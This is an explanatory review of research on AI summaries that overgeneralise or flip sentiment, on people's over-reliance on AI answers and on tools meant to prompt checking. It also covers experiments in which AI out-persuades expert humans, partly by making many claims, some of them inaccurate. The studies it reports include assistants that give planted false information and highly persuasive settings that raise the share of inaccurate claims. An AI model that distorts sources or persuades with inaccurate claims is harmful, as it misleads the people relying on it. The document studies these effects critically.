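In a summary of a scientific paper, keeping the limits of the finding matters more than tone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models made broader claims than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. This range applies only to those three models, not to AI summaries in general.

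Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. The newest models they named, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are from early 2025, and the trend may not have continued. Still, a model that is better at most tasks can be worse at summarising in one respect. A possible reason is that broad statements are shorter and easier to read than qualified ones, so a model that learns to write clearly may also learn to drop the qualifications.

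Telling a model to be faithful doesn't reliably stop it from changing the source's tone. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports on tests of 18 remedies, including an instruction not to omit anything or alter the sentiment. Some remedies worked for particular models and situations, but none worked for all of them, and some had unwanted side effects.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

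The 45% includes answers with faults other than factual errors, although news reports often present it as the share of wrong answers. The journalists found serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. An answer that gets every fact right but credits the wrong newspaper can therefore count towards the 45%. The 20% is closer to what most people mean by a wrong answer. Neither figure measures how often assistants make mistakes when summarising a text that the user supplies, because these assistants also had to find the news.

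### Distorted summaries and buying decisions

After a peer reviewer pointed out that none of these measurements shows how summaries affect readers, the San Diego team ran an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The summary readers were also willing to pay about 4.5% more.

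UC San Diego announced that customers are "32% more likely" to buy after reading a chatbot's summary of a review. The difference is actually 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. More importantly, the announcement sounds as if it applies to any summary, but Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that they used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive.

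Only about 4% of review summaries in the July data made this change. About 10% turned a positive review neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change what people say they would choose, but not that AI summaries increase sales overall.

### An experiment with reversed summaries

Shoppers on Amazon can often read both a summary and the reviews behind it. Amazon began testing AI summaries in 2023, and each one opens with the words "Customers say". In a preregistered experiment, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied how 278 people in the United States combined the two sources. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy a product. They judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, each in three stages:

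1. They saw the product's title, picture and description from Amazon.
2. They saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews.
3. They saw whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

After each stage, participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales. The researchers measured a source's influence by how much a rating changed right after the participant saw that source. They randomly assigned each participant to see either the summaries or the reviews first, and kept that order for all four products.

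For each product, the researchers took Amazon's summary and reversed its judgements by hand, leaving the rest unchanged. One version of the camera's summary described fast autofocus and easy menus, while the other described slow autofocus and clumsy menus. The four reviews were either all favourable (four or five stars) or all unfavourable (one or two stars), and participants saw only their text, not the star ratings. Each participant saw every combination of positive or negative summary and positive or negative reviews, so the summary and reviews disagreed for half of the products.

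On average, a summary moved the product rating by 0.64 points in the summary's direction, and the likelihood of buying by 0.61 points. The shifts varied widely. The table shows the shift in the product rating for someone with an average earlier rating, calculated from Wang and colleagues' coefficients.

| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before the reviews | 0.30 points up | 1.48 points down |
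| Summary after the reviews | 0.16 points up | 0.62 points down |

A negative summary that came first had about five times the effect of a positive one. Part of this difference may come from the rating scale. Participants had just read the seller's description, so many probably already had a good opinion of the product. Someone who starts at four out of five can go up by only one point but down by three. The statistical model adjusts for the earlier rating in the same way for positive and negative summaries, so it can't remove this effect. But real shoppers also start from the seller's description, so a negative summary may still influence them more than a positive one.

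### Order, and conflict between the sources

Summaries had much more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Wang and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. Anchoring fits the finding that summaries had much less influence after the reviews, but it fits less well with the finding that reviews had about as much influence after a summary as before one.

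There is also a simpler possible reason why late summaries have a weak effect. A summary adds little for someone who has just read four reviews, but the reviews can still add a lot for someone who has read only a summary. The researchers' test can't distinguish the two explanations because it compared the total change in ratings under each order, not whether the final rating stayed closer to the first source.

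The researchers had predicted that people would side with the summary when it disagreed with the reviews, but they sided with the reviews. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." In the researchers' model, disagreement raised the influence of the reviews on the product rating by 0.67 points and the influence of the summary by 0.08. When the two disagreed, participants left their rating unchanged 22.5% of the time after reading the reviews and 46.2% of the time after reading the summary.

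People who read the reviews can therefore overrule a misleading summary, but many shoppers may never read them. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. Amazon puts its summary above the reviews, where summaries had the most influence in the experiment.

Participants who sided with the reviews did not necessarily judge well. Amazon's summaries draw on themes from many purchases, whereas participants saw only four reviews, all from one end of the range, so a faithful summary deserves more weight than those reviews. The experiment can't show who judged well, because the researchers chose both sources to be one-sided. It measured influence, not how often people accept a wrong summary.

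The setting also limits how widely the results apply. Nobody spent money, the purchase was for an imaginary friend, and people can judge the four products largely from a description. Real summaries are also more measured than the reversed ones. A summary that mixes praise and criticism would probably influence people less, though they might also have less reason to doubt it.

### Whether people notice a summary's influence

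After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. The reviews had an average rank of 1.33, ahead of the description (2.31) and the summary (2.36). But in about 28% of cases, a participant ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. The reverse occurred in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues call the first pattern "unrecognized reliance" and conclude that people underestimate how much summaries influence them.

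The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the shifts in ratings. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they asked people which source had helped rather than which had changed their minds. Suppose a negative summary lowers a reader's rating from four to two, and negative reviews then leave it at two. By the researchers' measure, the summary had all the influence. Yet the reviews might have had the same effect if read first, and the reader could reasonably find them more helpful because they explain what went wrong with the product.

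The figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that summaries had the greater influence in about 27% to 28% of all cases, which is almost the same as the share in which people were more influenced by the summary but ranked the reviews higher. If both figures are right, almost nobody who was more influenced by a summary ranked it above the reviews. That would be surprising, because participants tended to rank a source higher the more it had changed their rating, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25.

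A better test would ask people how they would have rated the product without the summary, then compare their answers with the ratings of a group that never saw one. If people do underestimate the influence of summaries, warnings to distrust AI might not help much. The summaries influenced these participants even though they already valued them less than the reviews.

### AI summaries in search results

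A search page is a weaker test of a summary's influence because the reader also sees other results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a preregistered experiment, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

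People who saw a summary about benefits had attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable than people who saw no summary, and those who saw one about harms had attitudes 0.27 standard deviations less favourable. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average person in the control group to about its 60th percentile. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either.

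The differences between the two kinds of summary were not statistically significant, so they do not establish that warnings persuade people more. The two kinds had nearly equal effects on attitudes. The contrast with the Amazon-style experiment supports the suspicion that negative summaries had a strong effect there partly because the seller's description had first given people a good opinion of the product.

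Position also mattered less on the search page. Summaries at the top affected attitudes somewhat more than those in the middle, by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms. Only the difference for harms was significant on its own. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or support for policies. Order may have had a larger effect on the product ratings because participants in the Amazon-style experiment had to give a rating before they saw the second source, while people on a search page can look around before they form an opinion.

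Summaries about benefits changed attitudes more among people who trusted AI in general and among those who knew little about the issue. It may be sensible for someone who knows little to change her mind when given new information. The control group saw a page without a summary, so the experiment can't show whether an AI summary is more persuasive than a similar paragraph by a human. There is some evidence that summaries can mislead people. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to see polarised discussions on social media as balanced.

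### False answers about videos

People can skim a text for a word or a number, but with a video they may have to watch until the answer comes up. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which 917 people answered 8,253 questions about videos of up to five minutes. Some had only the videos, while others also had either a helpful AI assistant or one that gave false information.

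The deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points among people who had watched the part of the video that contained the answer, and by 29 to 32 points among those who had not. The people who skipped that part may have been less careful, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much watching protects someone. But they had also given up their main chance to notice that the answer was false. Those who watched usually had enough evidence to reject it. Similarly, participants in the Amazon-style experiment tended to side with the reviews once they had read them.

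## What makes people check an answer

People often overrule an assistant once they have seen the evidence, so researchers have tried to get them to check it more often. A good remedy has to help people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones. Telling them never to believe the assistant might stop them accepting wrong answers, but they would lose the right ones too.

Let r be the share of right answers that people accept. As before, p is the probability that the assistant is right, and o is the share of its wrong answers that people accept. If g is the chance that someone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one, the share of questions people get right is

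p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − o) × g.

Suppose a warning makes people ten percentage points less likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong, and everyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the warning corrects one answer in every 100 and replaces nine right answers with wrong ones. A warning that lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally reduces accuracy whenever the assistant is right more than half the time. It may still be worth giving if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as with the dose of a medicine.

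An ideal remedy would lower o without changing r. Payment combined with feedback did this in one of the puzzle experiments, but few people get either when they use an assistant at home.

### A chatbot and web search side by side

Yazan and colleagues tested whether having a search engine at hand prevents over-reliance on a chatbot. Each of six questions had four possible answers and appeared with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A button below the answer opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also write to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, or use any other website or AI tool. A randomly chosen half of the participants had a chatbot with a neutral tone, and the rest had one with a warm tone.

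On an average question, about 62% of participants opened at least one other page, 22% wrote to the chatbot and 28% did neither. Most people behaved similarly across the six questions. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages (pages other than AI tools and AI summaries) for all six, 63 for none and 54 for some.

People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, but they opened ordinary pages more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots in general opened such pages much less, and one of them wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." However, the researchers asked about trust after the six questions, so someone who looked up all six answers and found three mistakes may have reported less trust as a result.

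People who opened more ordinary pages to check an answer were also no more accurate, probably in part because the researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. A participant who checked that article would have found support for the wrong answer. The chance that a check finds an error (d in the earlier formula) should be higher for facts on which sources agree.

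Participants who used other AI tools more were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI to check the first. But participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at such questions.

The experiment can't show how often people check answers in everyday life. The search button encouraged checking, and most people who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install a tracking extension. The researchers also removed anyone who had accepted all six answers and finished in under five minutes, because they took this as a lack of effort, but some of those people may have been the most over-reliant.

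### The cost of too little trust

Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. Overall they were slightly less accurate, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Rejecting a right answer always produced an error, while participants who rejected a wrong one still had to pick the right answer from the three remaining options.

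Yazan and colleagues also count looking up every answer as under-reliance. That definition is too broad, because someone who checks a right answer and then accepts it loses only time. Checking every answer was reasonable with a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

Knowledge about chatbots was more useful than general suspicion. Participants who said they were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do significantly worse when it was right. They did not check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. This is a correlation, so teaching people the terms might not have the same effect.

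### Warm answers and clarifying questions

The warm chatbot gave the same information as the neutral one, but it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Its tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but it did affect which answers they accepted. In *Is That Clear?*, an assistant showed a different kind of friendliness by asking people about their preferences before giving advice, and this also affected which answers they accepted.

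| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 34% | 73% |
| Warm chatbot | 52% | 84% |
| Assistant that asked no questions | 39% | 61% |
| Assistant that asked questions first | 52% | 76% |

The figures for the neutral and warm chatbots are estimates for a participant who was average in other respects, calculated from the coefficients in Yazan and colleagues' statistical models. The researchers stress the effect on wrong answers because only that effect was statistically significant (p = 0.03). But the effect on right answers was almost as large in terms of odds and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that a warm tone makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong. Participants with the warm chatbot were not less accurate overall.

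*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, reports a preregistered experiment in which an AI assistant gave 477 people false health information, including the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational. Because the assistant never gave correct information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also helps people accept good advice.

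The assistant in *Is That Clear?* helped 180 people with everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Before answering, it asked a random half of them two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be installed within one. People could spot these errors by comparing the answer with a list of requirements beside it.

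Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they did not report more trust in the assistant. They accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 24 points, compared with 22 in the other group, so they had become less wary but were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

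Some of the extra acceptance may have been sensible, because the assistant fitted its advice to the preferences people had given. The other group got advice based on randomly chosen preferences, so they had more reason to ask for changes. This difference doesn't explain as well why people missed particular errors. They pointed out an error 23% of the time when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the time when it concerned another topic.

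After the tasks, the researchers explained each error and asked whether people had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific error had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong had accepted it in 90%, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Hindsight may have affected these reports, but they suggest that vague doubt rarely stops people from accepting a faulty paragraph unless it leads them to the error.

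### Expressed uncertainty

An assistant could express doubt more specifically by saying which answers it is unsure about. Kim and colleagues (2024) studied this with medical questions and let participants consult other sources. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that first-person uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", can make people rely less on an answer. According to Yazan and colleagues, web searches in Kim's experiment reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy. But people with access to the AI were less accurate overall than people without it, and they checked facts less often.

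A fall in reliance helps only if the assistant expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it hedges on 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones. A user who rejects every hedged answer rejects more right answers than wrong ones. If she checks them instead, the 150 answers she checks include 60 of the 100 errors.

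This assistant's hedges are quite informative, and real assistants' hedges may be less so. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* cites research in which models' expressed uncertainty matched their accuracy poorly. If an assistant hedges equally often on right and wrong answers, its hedges can only make people warier of both. Hedging also doesn't help people catch errors the assistant states confidently, and users who get used to hedges may check confident answers even less.

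### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the user more to examine, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Is That Clear?* summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations could increase reliance, while links to sources could help people reject wrong answers. Both could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. An explanation is most likely to expose an error when it contains a visible contradiction. For example, if a lease summary gives the notice period as one month but then says that a tenant leaving in June must give notice by March, the tenant can see that something is wrong without opening the lease.

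A link helps directly only if someone opens it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's prepared answers included working links, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited came from those links. Participants who wanted to check an answer mostly ran their own search. Links can still raise trust among people who never open them. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which users trusted answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. That trust typically fell when users checked the references and found them inaccurate.

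*Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* found that links to authoritative websites helped people assess ChatGPT's answers. But many still believed two false statements that the researchers had planted, one about a rare recovery and one about tremor symptoms.

### A button for checking

A separate tool could spare people the search by comparing an answer with evidence for them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes how Liao and Sundar tested this idea in their experiment at Penn State. Participants saw one of four designs:

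- no way to verify the information
- a small icon warning that it might be incorrect
- a button that they had to click before they could continue
- a button that they could click if they wanted to.

Nearly half of the people who had a choice clicked the button. Trust fell only among those who clicked, not among those who only saw the warning icon. People who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, so comparing the two groups can't show how much the check itself changed trust.

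Sundar called the verification option "a useful antidote", but the experiment tested it only with false information, so the ideal result was for everyone to trust the information less. A tool that cast doubt on every answer would have looked equally good. Testing the option with true information as well would show whether it reduces trust in false information without reducing trust in true information. The required click would also add work in everyday use, because people would have to make it for every right answer too.

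Outside an experiment, people may ignore a tool for checking answers. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use AI assistants for their own work. None of those working with Google's Gemini used its double-check feature. This group was small, but accuracy matters a great deal in their work, and they were not told beforehand that the study was about checking.

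### Steps that make people think first

Before ChatGPT was released, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied "cognitive forcing", which is meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for instance by asking them for their own answer before showing the AI's. This addresses a weakness of warning icons, which people can ignore.

*Is That Clear?* cites work in which steps that encouraged deliberation reduced over-reliance, but users rated them lower. A company that judges designs by user satisfaction might therefore drop an effective one. *Behavioral Indicators* adds that cognitive forcing takes mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice.

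The type of question matters too. In *Is That Clear?*, people who answered questions about their own preferences looked less closely at the advice that followed. The paper contrasts these with questions that prompt people to reason about an answer, which have helped users recognise flawed claims in earlier research. For example, asking a tenant which clause sets her notice period would send her to the lease, whereas asking when she plans to move would make the advice feel more personal.

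### Signs of over-reliance in clicks and keystrokes

These steps would be less annoying if they appeared only when someone was about to accept an answer carelessly. In *Behavioral Indicators*, 77 people worked with a GPT-4 chatbot on three kinds of task: ranking items for survival, summarising an article and planning a trip. The researchers planted false information in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by how much of it ended up in people's final work.

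A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses of at least three seconds. The researchers then used a computer method to group similar sequences of actions. They linked five patterns to high over-reliance:

1. People often copied and pasted, usually whole sections at once.
2. They started without reading the task carefully.
3. They kept returning to the chatbot's answers.
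4. They moved around the page coarsely, going to its most prominent parts.
5. They hesitated over false information and asked about it, but then accepted it.

People who relied less on the false information read the task carefully at the start, edited text after pasting it and worked more independently once they had verified an answer.

A program could look for these patterns while someone is working. If a user pasted three paragraphs and moved on without changing a word, the program could highlight a claim and suggest checking it. The fifth pattern would be especially useful to detect, because the user already has a doubt and may only need help resolving it.

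The log records how someone treats an answer, but over-reliance also depends on whether the answer is wrong. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and a user pastes right and wrong answers in the same way, only one alarm in 20 will concern a wrong answer, and she might soon learn to dismiss the alarms. A better program would also estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter. It would still have to record what people do on their screens, which many would not want.

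The experiment may have encouraged copying, because the researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made its help necessary. They present the patterns as a first step toward detection during use, but a program would have to recognise them in other people and tasks before anyone could rely on its warnings.

### Scrutiny in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs that users were checking answers in 98,007 real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They used a language model to classify what users wrote after each answer. If an assistant had told the tenant that her notice period was one month, "Where does the lease say that?" would count as checking, and "The lease says three months" as challenging. Going on to her next question would count as accepting.

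Users checked or challenged the assistant in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to answers they could have checked. Nobody knows which of those answers were right, so this figure doesn't measure how often users judged well, and the remaining 71.3% doesn't measure how often they over-relied on the assistant. A model classified the replies. One human reviewer agreed with it on 89% of a sample it had labelled as checks and 92% of a sample it had labelled as challenges, but nobody measured how many it had missed.

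In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants opened other pages without writing to the chatbot on about half of the questions, so a record of the chat alone would have missed roughly two thirds of the cases in which people did anything beyond reading the answer. The share missed could be much lower in everyday use, where no search button appears below each question, but the 28.7% figure is still likely to understate how often people check.

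Self-reports do not establish how often people check AI answers. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than one in three users regularly verified AI output, but 143 of the 180 participants in *Is That Clear?* said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves.

In Biswas and Lin's data, the features that designers hope will prompt checking were only weakly linked to it. The ratio of checking to accepting was about 10% higher after answers with uncertain wording than after other answers, and about 23% higher when the assistant suggested checking. These comparisons adjust for the topic, the model and other factors, but assistants may still hedge most on questions that would have made users doubtful anyway. The features of an answer predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than chance. The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation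 were somewhat better predictors.

Users also had little to check. About 32% of the answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or another authority, although a small audit suggests that about a third of these were false detections. Only 1.3% included a web address. Some users may have seen links that are missing from the released records, but users who saw no link had to find the source themselves.

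Scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged answers at least 71% of the time. These conversations were more common when users first asked for technical help (14%) than for help with writing (5%). A programmer quickly finds out when a suggested fix has failed, whereas a draft letter may have nothing that needs checking.

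This variation is a reason to be cautious about dividing people into those who always check and those who never do. Yazan and colleagues gave everyone six difficult factual questions in a row, and little depended on the answers. The same person might look up every answer in such a test and none while planning dinner. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 11% of participants said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter and "more like 70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide when to check, although higher stakes do not make the assistant less accurate.

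## AI against expert human persuaders

Checking an assistant's answers protects people from errors, but an assistant can also change someone's mind with true claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better than skilled people at changing minds. Their four preregistered experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They later revised the paper, so its current figures differ from those in early press reports.

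### How the experiments measured persuasion

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text chat (median length 14 minutes) with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned the partners and did not tell participants whether theirs was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead.

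The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their first ratings. If people who discussed a proposal end at 60 on average and similar people in the control group end at 50, the effect is 10 points. Many small shifts or a few large ones can produce the same average, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

The researchers used six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told them to persuade by providing information. They also recruited strong human opponents. In a four-round tournament, 1,154 ordinary people competed at persuasion, and 87 of the best went on to the main experiment. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research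 on them. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best performer in each group could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

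AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average. Its smallest lead was over the debaters, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the first two experiments, AI was more persuasive than people on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and no individual person had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

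AI had a less clear lead in *This House Debates AI* (2026), in which independent raters judged written debates between a language model and experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21. A debater has to answer an opponent in front of an audience, whereas in the British experiments nobody argued the other side. If both sides of a real campaign used AI, their effects might largely cancel out.

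### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could argue with it, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's views. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

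Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.5. They still trailed AI by 4.1 points. Before the coaching they had trailed by 6.0 points in their own experiment. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with AI's average over all three experiments.)

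In the second experiment, the researchers also limited one version of the AI to about 55 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. These limits closely matched the debaters in the first experiment, who had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The limited AI only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

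The experiment suggests that AI's advantage depends on how much it can write in the time available. Speed and length were limited together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the limited version made about 12. Participants rated the limited version about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood fell only about half as much.

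Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that the quantity of information matters. Nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, and a longer reply also has room to explain a point properly or answer more objections. The tie with the debaters doesn't fit the explanation perfectly either. The reported increase of 54%, or 1.6 claims, implies that the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, well under half as many as the limited AI, yet they were just as persuasive. Perhaps human debaters persuade more with each claim, or perhaps persuasion also depends on things that the number of claims doesn't capture.

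### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment used real money because people can change a rating on a scale without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a chat, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders were canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves.

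People gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI, and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The paper describes AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

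The canvassers had to type, although they presumably do most of their fundraising by speaking to people. Giving away part of a small windfall is also much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment. The experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so it can't show whether the quantity of information explains the donations too. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

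In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision.

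A single chat therefore has little effect after most of a year. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. People also talk to assistants repeatedly, and these experiments did not test whether the effects of those conversations accumulate.

### More claims, less accuracy

Researchers instructed the AI models in these experiments to provide information because that strategy had worked best in an earlier, larger study. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political positions with 19 models. The researchers tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The instruction to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as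 possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

The researchers then had an AI model with web search check 466,769 of the claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings of a sample agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

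The team also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average setting | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Someone talking to the most persuasive combination would meet nearly seven inaccurate claims in one conversation, instead of about one.

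The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than before. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the settings, making more inaccurate claims was also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, for instance because a model runs out of solid evidence and keeps going.

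Participants in the 2026 experiments gave little sign of noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes of opinion. To protect themselves, participants would have had to look claims up, and checking 37 claims at one minute each would have taken more than twice as long as the chat.

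Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate, so these findings do not mean that AI persuades less honestly than people. A persuader can use a large quantity of information to spread either truth or error, and the experiments do not show which an AI campaign would spread.

### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

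Personalisation added little to AI's persuasiveness in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, despite a common fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each individual. The researchers tested several methods. In one, the model received the participant's first rating and the reasons for it. In others, the researchers also used nine further details, such as age, gender and party, to train the model or to choose its replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a relative gain of about 5%, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Instructing the model to use facts added about 2.3 points.

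Other studies appear to show larger gains. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans for short debates against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

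| Comparison | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data, against a human without it | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data, against a human without it | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with personal data, against GPT-4 without it | +49% | −3% to +128% |

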